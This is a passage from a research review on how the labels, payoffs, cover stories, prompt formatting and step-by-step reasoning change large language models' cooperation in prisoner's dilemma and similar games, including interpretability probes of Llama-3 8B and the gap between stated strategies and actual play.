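The two remaining sets use stag hunt payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking cooperates at a rate of 0.50 in one and 0.66 in the other, far above its 0.17 in the original game, so the payoffs affect it much more than the names do. Mistral Large cooperates at 0.64 and 0.95. The names again change its rate by about 0.3, but because the captions are in doubt, it is unclear which names produced the higher rate.

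Georgousis and colleagues also reversed the rules of rock-paper-scissors, so that scissors beat rock, rock beat paper and paper beat scissors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 played about as well as before, while Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 became more erratic. This is a weaker test than Ong's. The equilibrium under either set of rules is to play each move a third of the time, so a model that mixes its moves evenly does equally well whether or not it notices the swap. Noticing helps only against an opponent who plays predictably.

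### Randomising letters and positions

A model may favour the letter J over F, or the first option over the second, regardless of the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs alone would lead a model to cooperate in half of its games, but a preference for J makes it pick that letter 10 percentage points more often. A study will then measure a cooperation rate of 0.60 if J always means cooperation and 0.40 if J always means defection.

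In Ong's neutral version, X and Y exchange roles in the swap, so half the difference between the cooperation rates before and after it gives a rough estimate of any preference for X. This estimate is 7 points for Mistral-Nemo with reasoning and 5 without. For GPT-4o, it is 2.5 points towards X without reasoning and 2.5 points towards Y with it. None of these estimates is more than twice its standard error. The prompt also always offered "X or Y", so a preference for the letter X would look the same as a preference for the first option.

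*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tries to cancel such preferences by randomising. For each game, its software draws one of six pairs of letters (J and F, Q and X, R and H, Y and W, T and N, or P and M), and it shuffles the order of the options in every round. If each letter names cooperation as often as defection, a preference for J raises cooperation in half of the J and F games and lowers it equally in the other half, so the average returns to 0.50. Drawing from several pairs also keeps any one letter's associations from dominating the result. This helps because R, T and P usually stand for reward, temptation and punishment in writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and a model may well have read a good deal of it.

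Randomising which letter stands for which move hides a model's preference for a letter but doesn't remove it. A model that always picked J would cooperate in half of its games, as would one that chose at random. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to report the cooperation rate separately for each assignment of letters to moves. A fixed preference for a letter pulls the average towards 50%, so it can't explain rates well above or below that, such as 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano or 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

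In this design, the letters keep their meaning throughout a game, though their order on the page changes. Giving them new meanings in every round would balance them faster, but it would probably make the history much harder to follow. Suppose J means cooperation in round one and both players choose it, but F means cooperation in round two. To reciprocate, a model now has to choose F. If it copies the letter J, it defects, and an analyst will mistake its failure to translate the letters for a betrayal. If the meanings change at random, a model that copies letters will cooperate half of the time whatever its partner does.

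A researcher could avoid this by changing the letters only between games. Rewriting the whole history in the current letters before each round would also avoid it, but the prompt would then contradict the model's own earlier answers. Listing the points that each past move earned would still leave the model to work out from them what the letters meant in each round. None of these experiments changed the letters' meanings during a game, so the size of the effect is unknown.

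### Scoring a statement against a move

Swapped payoffs make it ambiguous whether a model has done what it said. When Ong named the game, GPT-4o's reasoning recommended tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating. After the swap, the model chose the move called "cooperate" in all 20 runs. The say-do gap in the opening round is 0 if the researcher scores that move by its name and 1 if they score it by its payoffs, which make it a defection. The Claude instance that proposed to "cooperate" by choosing the uncooperative option poses the same problem.

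Ordinary studies seldom swap the payoffs, but asking about a game in words and playing it with lettered moves still measure different things. A model asked about the "prisoner's dilemma" can answer from what people have written about the game, where tit-for-tat is famous, but when the moves are called X and Y, it has to work out from the payoffs which one is cooperative. If Mistral Large stated its strategy as accurately as possible for moves named Cooperate and Defect, then played with moves named Stag and Hare, a study would measure a gap of about 0.30, due entirely to the names. Llama 3.3 70B would show no gap under the same procedure.

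Asking in the game's own letters removes this difference, but the model may still reason in terms of cooperating and defecting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* prints sample answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes that it will cooperate and GPT-5 Nano writes that it should defect, although their rules mention only Option J and Option F. Models that translate the letters this readily may play much the same under either set of names. The study can't confirm this because it never named the moves Cooperate and Defect, so it has no second rate to compare.

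## What the words Cooperate and Defect do inside a model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) measured both rates in *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, which also appeared as *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Using the standard prompt described earlier, they had four open models play the prisoner's dilemma with moves named Cooperate and Defect, and again with moves named Circle and Square. They also looked inside one of the models as it chose.

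### Five versions of one game

The four models, all from 2024, are the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3 and the 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with instructions to maximise its own total payoff over many rounds. In the basic setting, each model had to answer every round with one word.

The first version of the prompt names the game and mentions that both players defect in equilibrium. The second leaves out the equilibrium. The third presents a neutral task without the game's name, the fourth rescales the payoffs, and the fifth replaces Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square.

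The three larger models cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 1.00 as long as the words Cooperate and Defect remained. When Circle and Square replaced those words, the rates were 0.52, 0.36 and 0.47. All three models cooperated in every round of the first version, the named game, so the frame shift between the first version and the last is about 0.5 to 0.6. That is far more than Ong found for GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo under standard payoffs.

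Llama-3 8B moved the other way, with its cooperation rate rising from 0.02 in the named game to 0.72 with Circle and Square. The new labels don't explain all of the increase, because the model also cooperated more in two versions that kept the words Cooperate and Defect but didn't name the game. Its rates there were 0.51 and 1.00. Since 0.72 lies between them, it is unclear whether the labels themselves make this model more or less cooperative.

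Little of this is due to chance. In the named game, the larger models' rates didn't vary at all over ten runs each, and Llama-3 8B's rate had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point over fifteen runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report these results as a "Nash distance", √(2a² + 2b²), where a and b are the two players' cooperation rates. The distance is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. When the rates are equal, it is twice the cooperation rate, so the 8B model's distance of 0.045 means that it cooperated in about 2% of rounds. An earlier version of the study gave this model a distance of 1.24 in the same setting. The difference is much too large to be sampling error, so something in the setup probably changed between the versions.

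The distance measures how far play is from the equilibrium of a single round. It therefore counts 50 rounds of mutual cooperation as the worst possible deviation, although cooperation can also be an equilibrium of a repeated game. The larger models also did not cooperate unconditionally. When each of them played Llama-3 8B in the earlier version, the distance was 0.063. Over 50 rounds, that is only possible if one player cooperated once and the other twice. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both produce this result against a partner that cooperates in the first round and defects in every later one.

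If the larger models do retaliate like this, the drop with Circle and Square may exaggerate how much their strategy changed, as in the earlier example of two tit-for-tat players.

### Games that never had the words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs, called each one a "Two-Player Decision Task", and randomly assigned Circle and Square to the moves. Every model played each game three times with random sampling and once with its most likely answer in every round. The sampled results were fairly stable. The median standard deviation of the distance within a game was 0.065, though it exceeded 0.2 in about one in six cases.

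Six of the 48 games have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In another six, both players also have dominant moves, but no other outcome is better for both than the one those moves produce. The table gives the average distance for each group and the distance in the named prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Named prisoner's dilemma | Six unnamed dilemmas | Six other games with dominant moves |
|---|---|---|---|
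| Llama-3 8B | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Without the familiar wording, Qwen2.5 72B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. Yet every model still played farther from equilibrium in the dilemmas than in the other games. With six games in each group, this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with models still tending to cooperate because of the payoffs rather than the words.

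In one of the dilemmas, the models' cooperation ranking is the reverse of that in the named game. Mutual cooperation gives the players 6 and 7 points, mutual defection gives them 5 and 6, and a lone defector gets 7 or 8. Llama-3 8B, which almost never cooperated in the named game, had a distance of 1.92 here, or a cooperation rate of about 96%. The rates for Llama-3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B were about 56%, 21% and 4%, if both copies cooperated equally often.

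Label order complicates the comparison. The standard prompt lists Cooperate before Defect, both among the actions and in the final question, so a habit of choosing the first option would count as cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that label order matters when the labels are neutral, so the models' choices between Circle and Square may partly reflect that order rather than the payoffs.

### The words or the famous game

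One explanation for the larger models' cooperation is that they have learned from human writing to associate "cooperate" with doing the right thing and "defect" with betrayal. They would then tend to choose "cooperate" in almost any game. The other explanation is that they identify the game as a prisoner's dilemma and draw on what people have written about it, including the advice to start by cooperating.

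Removing the game's name and rescaling its payoffs takes away two of the clues that a model could use to recognise the game, but leaves the words Cooperate and Defect in place. If recognising the game from those clues caused the cooperation, cooperation should have fallen. It hardly fell in the three larger models, but it fell sharply when the words were removed, which favours association as the explanation. For Llama-3 8B the name evidently mattered, but it made the model defect, so this model doesn't take the advice to start by cooperating from the title and the remarks around it.

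The test can't isolate the effect of the association, though, because a model could recognise the prisoner's dilemma from the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" alone. They are the standard names of the moves in this game, and few other texts offer a choice between them. Replacing them could therefore remove both the association and the last clue to which game it is. A sixth version could separate the two by keeping the title "Prisoner's Dilemma" but labelling the moves Circle and Square. If recognising the game is enough, cooperation should return. A seventh could use words that sound just as friendly but have no link to the game, such as Share and Keep.

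Another way to test recognition is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as Ong did by swapping them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) combines this with renaming. It compares a standard game with a version that has a new story and labels but the same payoffs, and with a version in which cooperation is strictly dominant. It then classifies each model as following the payoffs, the remembered script or a mixture. A change in the renamed version alone would not separate the effects of association and recognition, because both the story and the labels are new.

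### Reading a provisional answer after each layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the models compute the equilibrium move and then suppress it. Their evidence comes from inside Llama-3 8B. A model of this type represents text as lists of numbers, which each layer adjusts in turn by adding to them. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the numbers into a score for every token, and the scores become probabilities.

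The *logit lens* applies that final conversion after every earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) after noticing that the provisional answers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gradually settle on the final one. The post warns that the lens shows only some of what is going on. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that the model may neither output nor use a word that ranks high in a middle layer.

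In the named game, the lens favours Defect through most of Llama-3 8B's 32 layers. Late in the network it shifts towards Cooperate, which reaches 0.952 in the second-to-last layer and falls to 0.393 after the last. This late rise does not occur with neutral labels. In the version of the model without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), Cooperate rises higher, to about 0.99, and does not fall back at the end. The lean towards "Cooperate" therefore seems to come from the original training text, as the association explanation predicts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the two versions using an older procedure, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

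These figures compare only the probabilities of two words. If the model gave Cooperate a probability of 0.20% and Defect 0.01%, the reading would be 0.20/0.21, or 95%, even though nearly all of the probability lay on other words. This is a concern here because the internal tests leave out the chat template, the set of markers that shows an assistant model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. When Llama-3 8B continues the untagged prompt, it writes "Please respond with your answer" instead of a move. The tests also use histories that the researchers wrote. In actual play, the same model chose Cooperate about 2% of the time, while the final reading in the internal tests was 39%.

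The lens can also be biased. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the end of the network. In two other models, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They corrected for this by training a separate translation for each layer, the tuned lens. A late swing towards a single word needs to be checked for these biases, particularly when that word appears several times in the prompt.

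The readings also don't track behaviour well. Llama-3 8B's lens readings looked much the same even where rewording reversed its play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report one match between internal readings and moves, but it depends on treating a Nash distance of 0.00 as full cooperation. By their own definition, a distance of 0.00 means that both players always defect, so the reading and the moves disagree.

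Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect such mismatches. They recorded the internal activity of four open models in 144 one-round games, and in all four they could tell from that activity which move the payoffs favoured. But once they controlled for the payoffs, the strength of this internal signal reliably predicted the choice only in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. The untuned version made nearly identical choices, apparently by a different mechanism. Finding the equilibrium move at some layer of a model therefore doesn't show that the model was going to play that move and something stopped it.

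### Forcing the internal signal

To show cause and effect, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the choice changes too. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos derived a direction v by taking the average internal state after histories full of cooperation and subtracting the average after histories in which the opponent defected. *Clamping* then sets the amount of this direction to a fixed value c. If h is the state and v has length 1, the new state is

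h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

The first subtraction removes whatever amount of v the state contained, and the last term adds the chosen amount. The prompt stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the intervention.

At layer 22 of Llama-3 8B, setting c to −30 reduced the probability of Cooperate, relative to Defect, from 0.39 to 0.000, and setting c to +30 raised it to 0.925. This shows that a component of the model's state can control its preference between the two words, but not that this component produces the late rise under ordinary conditions, or that anything similar happens in the three larger models, which are the ones that cooperate in the named game.

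An attempt to reproduce the direction also failed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction with three sets of prompts. The three new directions were almost identical to one another but nearly at right angles to the original. They also tried three random directions. The table shows the probability of Cooperate, which is 0.39 without any intervention.

| Direction | Clamped to −30 | Clamped to +30 |
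|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Re-extracted, first set | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| Re-extracted, second set | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| Re-extracted, third set | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random, first | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random, second | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random, third | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Two of the re-extracted directions made the model less cooperative whichever way it was pushed. Two of the random ones roughly doubled the probability of Cooperate at −30, so a strong push can change this choice even along a direction unrelated to cooperation. Only the original direction gives full control both ways. But since the stated method now produces a different direction, it is unclear what the original represents. It might represent cooperation, the partner's past behaviour or a tendency to write the word "Cooperate".

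In the same work, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos first reported that switching off individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions in the text, changed nothing. They later found that their code had never switched any heads off, and that the seven published values were copies of the baseline. They have since rebuilt the experiment with a check that the heads are switched off.

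The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" make a large difference to how the bigger models play, and the evidence for this is much firmer than the explanation of why it happens. Llama-3 8B has an internal lean towards "Cooperate" that researchers can measure and, with one particular vector, control, but it is still unclear whether this lean explains the models' play.

### One-word answers and reasoned ones

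The same four models also played the named game in a setting where the prompt told them to reason step by step and then state their move. Llama-3 70B, which had cooperated in every round when it answered with one word, now defected in nearly every round. The game, payoffs, title and move labels were unchanged.

The other models reacted less uniformly. Qwen2.5 32B's distance fell from 2.00 to an average of 0.44 over ten runs, but the standard deviation was 0.75, so the runs must have ended very differently. The earlier version of the study, with a single run in each setting, reported a distance of 1.84 for this model and concluded that reasoning breaks the habit of cooperation only in models above 70 billion parameters. The ten-run average does not support that conclusion. Llama-3 8B hardly cooperated, whether or not it reasoned step by step.

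The wording of the permission to reason also mattered. A third prompt included the words "may reason privately" and a statement that the opponent would not see the reasoning. With this prompt, Llama-3 70B had an average distance of 0.93, roughly halfway between its other two results. Perhaps the model sometimes skipped the reasoning because it was optional, or perhaps the statement that the opponent wouldn't see the reasoning changed its content.

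Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found a similar shift within single rounds. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the words Cooperate and Defect, but did not name the game. In each round they forced the model to answer once before reasoning and again afterward. Against opponents that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat, the probability of Defect was between 0.27 and 0.34 before reasoning and between 0.65 and 0.94 afterward.

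More defection was not always better play. The prompt gave a 70% probability of another round, though every game lasted 30 rounds. At those odds, cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent was the better choice, but reasoning led the model to switch from cooperating to defecting. The answers it gave before reasoning are also somewhat artificial, since this model was trained to reason before it replies.

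Reasoning doesn't push every model towards defection, however. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled the moves Option A and Option B and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They told the models to aim for long-term rewards and said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Llama-3.3 70B and a coding version of Qwen2.5 32B kept cooperating for up to 500 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in only 21% when it could see the last 80. The instruction to aim for long-term rewards gives models an argument for cooperating when they reason.

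*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less than other models in games where a group shares the benefits of its members' contributions. But in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 mostly responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did, and they cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was plainly the better choice. Reasoning seems to make a model attend more to payoffs and partners, and the effect on cooperation depends on the game.

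The difference between reasoned and one-word answers is a serious problem for measuring the say-do gap. Researchers usually let a model state its strategy in prose, where it can weigh the payoffs as it writes, and then record its moves as single words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not ask for a stated strategy. But suppose Llama-3 70B, asked how it would play, reasoned to the same conclusion it reached step by step and said it would always defect. It would then cooperate in all 50 rounds of the one-word game. Its stated cooperation rate would be near 0 and its played rate 1.00, which is almost the largest gap possible, even though the action labels would be the same in both cases.

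The model would also, unexpectedly, behave better than it said it would. Matching the labels can't remove this gap. The researcher has to give the model the same chance to reason when it states its strategy as when it plays, either by asking for the strategy in a bare format, such as one forced choice for each possible history, or by letting the model think before every move.

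## Cover stories and instructions around the same payoffs

Changing a game's title can change how people play it, even if the moves and payoffs stay the same. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma that they called the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. They ran one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots and their instructors. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews eleven experiments on such titles. For the 2004 study, it lists seven rounds, 48 players and a cooperation rate 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game.

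Liberman and colleagues also had other people predict the players' choices. These people greatly underestimated the effect of the game's title, both in the first round and over the whole game. In these experiments, the title predicted play better than the players' reputations, which did not separate those who cooperated from those who defected. People use a reputation to predict how a player will act, much as they might use a model's stated strategy.

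Later experiments found smaller effects. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a difference of 18.5 points among 448 players, about half the original figure, and a 2020 experiment with 204 players found 10.7. In an experiment with 52 players, cooperation was 8.9 points lower under the Community title than under a title about bankers. The differences come mostly from comparing a cooperative title with a competitive one. According to the 2023 review, no experiment comparing a title with a neutral version found a significant effect. This fits Engel and Rand's conclusion that people who get no story supply a cooperative one themselves.

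### Preferences or expectations

A game's title might make players care more about their partner, or it might make them expect more cooperation from the partner. To test which, Ellingsen and colleagues compared a version in which both players chose at the same time with one in which they chose in turn. A title that changes preferences should affect both versions, but one that changes only expectations should not affect a player who has already seen the partner's move. The researchers found no effect when players chose in turn, and took this as evidence that titles change expectations.

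Expectations alone can't make a purely selfish player cooperate in a single round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, the expected gain from defecting is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. This is always positive and grows with q, so a selfish player who expects a friendlier partner has more reason to defect. A title can raise cooperation through expectations only if players already want to cooperate with partners who cooperate.

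*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the opposite effect, with players in a repeated game contributing more when it was called the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the expectations account, though not conclusively, because people who have decided to cooperate may report hopeful expectations to match. The two accounts also overlap, since a partner's expectations give a player who hates letting others down a reason to cooperate.

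The 2023 review includes a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each player got 20 points and could put any number of them into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the account by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player got back 0.4 points for each point contributed. Players first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table of what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, and finally played ten rounds in changing groups.

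The title affected neither the single contribution nor the table, but over the ten rounds people contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. The table is a stated strategy with money at stake, so the title changed how people played without changing the rule they stated. The expectations account predicts this, because filling in the table requires no guess about the others. However, it doesn't explain why the single contribution, which does require a guess, stayed the same. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by telling it the partner's move before it chooses, then checking whether the title still affects its choice.

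### Friends, firms and heads of state

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari used full cover stories instead of titles. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which are now several generations old. They combined five stories with four games and ran each combination 300 times per model. The stories involved two heads of state at a summit, two chief executives, two industry leaders making an environmental commitment, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends looking for a compromise.

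The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (also called chicken) and prisoner's delight. In snowdrift, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In prisoner's delight, cooperating is the best move whatever the other player does.

GPT-4 nearly always made the same choice each time it played a given combination of story and game. In four of the stories, it generally cooperated in the stag hunt and prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games. In the story about friends, it cooperated in all four games. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in prisoner's delight, where defecting only loses points.

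Lorè and Heydari conclude that the story mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5 and that the reverse was true for GPT-4. They measured how much each story and each game helped to predict a model's choices, and for GPT-3.5 all five stories ranked above all four games. But neither the stories nor the games affected GPT-3.5 much. Its most important predictor, the story about the two friends, scored only 0.0156. The same story scored 0.161 for GPT-4, about ten times as much, even though the game mattered more than the story for that model.

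### Realistic stakes and bare payoffs

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 1,535 high-stakes stories. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from entries in a catalogue of AI risks, fitting each to one of six games. Of these stories, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must choose whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them rapidly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy. The story describes the outcomes in words, without points.

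The table shows how often two copies of a model both cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma stories.

| Model | Both cooperate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 |
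| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 |

The average is 0.47, and chance explains little of the spread. When the researchers reran 13 of the models five times on a subset of the stories, the overall scores across all six games varied by only 1.6 points.

The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the same stories and compared 14 models. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average, and an equilibrium 7.7 points more often. Most of the change came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, which reached the best joint outcome 15 to 30 points less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok moved in the opposite direction.

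Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs make models reason in a more self-interested way. The numbers could also have supplied information missing from the stories. The weapons story, for example, makes clear that deploying alone is the minister's best outcome, but not how much better it is than mutual limits. The type of game was fairly clear without numbers, since two people who independently classified 30 of the stories agreed on 26.

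The last version removed the stories and kept only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The models chose the equilibrium 91.2% of the time on average, so both copies cooperated in at most about 9% of these games, compared with 47% when there was a story. The standard deviation was 21.8 points, so some results were far from the average.

The models' written reasoning suggests that cover stories give them something to consider besides points, which a prompt containing only payoffs mostly doesn't. Cobben and colleagues had another model classify 12,255 reasoning traces from four models across all six games. When the outcome was the best one for both players, arguments about total welfare were 21 percentage points more common, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common. These results are only correlations.

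The order of the options also affected the models' success in 180 stories where two players succeed only by choosing the same option. With explicit payoffs, the models succeeded 85% of the time, against 50% for random choice. Part of this success came from a tendency to choose the first option, which makes two copies of a model agree if both see the same order. When the researchers shuffled the order, the success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, though it fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

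### Moral wording, personas and memory

Many studies keep the game abstract and change only the instructions around it. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier audit, which had found that the layout of a model's persona could reverse its play. They kept the audit's ten-round games and 30 runs per condition.

The canonical instructions name the prisoner's dilemma and call the moves Cooperate and Defect. A moralised version leaves out the game's name and has the model either cooperate "fairly" or "exploit" the other person for personal gain. A third version describes the moves in terms of risk. The researchers also varied the layout of the persona and whether the history of play appeared as a table or in sentences.

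The table shows how each change affected the cooperation rate between two copies of a model, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical to moralised instructions | +19.3* | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2* |
| Canonical to risk instructions | +4.7 | +3.3* | −7.5 | −6.7* |
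| Persona from prose to bullet list | −75.2* | −77.7* | −35.7* | −1.3* |
| Persona from prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3* | −36.0* | −7.7* |
| History from table to sentences | −6.2* | +0.2 | +9.0 | +0.5 |

Moral wording made a large, reliable difference only in GPT-5.2. It's unclear which part of the wording was responsible, because this version changed the move labels, the tone and the name of the game together. The risk instructions mistakenly call cooperating "safer" and defecting "riskier", which contradicts the payoffs the models saw below them. A cooperator can end up with 0 points, while a defector always gets at least 1.

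GPT-5.2's cooperation rate with the prose persona also differs between two tests. It cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the test of persona layouts, but it must have started at 80.7% or less in the test of moral wording, because its rate rose by 19.3 points there. Some other setting probably differed between the tests and changed cooperation by about 17 points, almost as much as the moral wording did.

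The persona versions differ slightly in content as well as layout. The prose version tells the model to adjust its strategy "while staying competitive", whereas the bullet list has a separate item telling it to stay strategic and competitive. This more prominent instruction could reduce cooperation, but it can't explain the 75-point drop by itself, because the table contains the same item and GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy almost as often with the table as with prose.

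Compared with prose, the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 59 points when it played simple programs, but by only 1 point when it played a copy of itself. With the table, GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy about 97% of the time, yet in the earlier audit by Ye and colleagues it defected against a program that always cooperates, apparently from the first round on. A model can't tell a program from a copy before the first move, so the two prompts probably differed in some other way. One difference may be that the history calls the partner "Opponent" in games against programs and "Other agent" in games between copies.

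Ye and colleagues found that changing the persona from prose to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against programs and by 75 when it played against a copy of itself. They attribute the larger shift between copies to interaction, since one copy's defection can provoke the other's. That is plausible, but if the prompts also differed between the two settings, part of the increase may come from the wording. Their software also recorded a defection when a model twice failed to give a readable answer, much like the software that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited.

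Other results show little effect from a story. In a single run of a 2025 public goods experiment, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate was 93.5% with a story about a community project and 94.0% without it. The rate was already so high that a cooperative story could raise it only slightly, so a competitive story would have been a harder test. Still, the same model hardly responded when Cobben and colleagues added payoffs to their stories, and it kept cooperating when Georgousis and colleagues renamed the moves Stag and Hare. A strong tendency to cooperate may make its play less sensitive to many changes of wording.

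### When a story adds information

A cover story merely renames a game if it adds no information relevant to the player's choice. Writing the history in sentences instead of a table, for example, only changes the wording. Most cover stories add relevant information, such as who the partner is, whether the players will meet again, who else the outcome affects or what other people would consider acceptable. A player can have good reasons to respond to any of these.

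For example, suppose a player values each of a friend's points at α times one of their own. If the friend cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when α is above 2/3. If the friend defects, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α, so cooperating is better when α is above 1/4. A player who values the friend's points more than two thirds as much as their own should therefore cooperate whatever the friend does. The printed payoffs are the same as in a game between strangers, but they leave out how much the player values the friend's points.

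A story about friends or neighbouring firms can also imply that the players will deal with each other again, which can make cooperation worthwhile. When GPT-4 played as one of two friends, it stressed the long-term relationship over the immediate payoff, but Lorè and Heydari note that the description of the game explicitly contradicted this. Caring about a friend would have been a fair response to the story, but counting on future rounds meant ignoring the rules. Both reasons lead to cooperation, so the move alone can't show which one GPT-4 acted on.

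The effects of norms are harder to separate from those of names. Mieth and colleagues cite evidence that people judge defection as morally unacceptable in the Community Game but adequate in the Wall Street Game. Players can therefore infer from a game's title alone what others will think of a move. The word "exploit" in the moralised instructions conveys disapproval more directly, which may be one reason GPT-5.2 cooperates more after reading them.

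Stories like the weapons example bring in people outside the game. An arms race between the two ministers could start a war by accident, whereas the points in a bare prisoner's dilemma go only to the two players. A model that accepts limits on weapons but defects for points has not contradicted itself unless it said it would treat the two alike. The large difference Cobben and colleagues found between stories and bare payoffs is therefore strong evidence that context matters, but it does little to show that models are inconsistent.

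Responding sensibly to new information doesn't guarantee a good result. Cobben and colleagues also added contracts or messages between the players to their chicken stories, in which the worst outcome occurs if neither side gives way. Models that were told the other side would give way often held their course, which is the best reply if the other side does give way. But when both sides reasoned like this, they reached the worst outcome, which rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

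None of these experiments compared the models' choices with strategies they had stated in advance, so they measured frame shifts in play but not say-do gaps. The distinction between renaming and informing affects how to interpret those gaps. If a model says it would cooperate with a friend and then defects against an unnamed player for points, the crossed gap is as large as it can be, but both answers may suit their situations. If GPT-5.2 states its strategy with a persona in prose and then plays differently with the same persona in bullets, a change of situation can't justify the gap, because only the formatting differs.

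To find out whether a story changes how the model understands the game or only renames it, a researcher could ask the model, under each version, what it expects the partner to do, whether they will meet again and whom the outcome affects. Similar answers would suggest that the story only renamed the game, and a large shift in play would be hard to justify. The researcher should ask these questions in separate runs, because answering them first could change the model's move.

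## Asking about a game versus playing its rounds

Even when the labels, story and instructions match, the interface can differ. Researchers use four main interfaces to obtain strategies from language models, and the table lists them from least to most like playing the game.

| Interface | History the model reads | Who produced the history | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | None | Nobody | Prose, often with reasons |
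| Question about one round | One round | The researchers | One move |
| Supplied transcript | Two or more rounds | The researchers | One move |
| Live game | All rounds so far, or the latest ones | The model and its opponent | One move per round |

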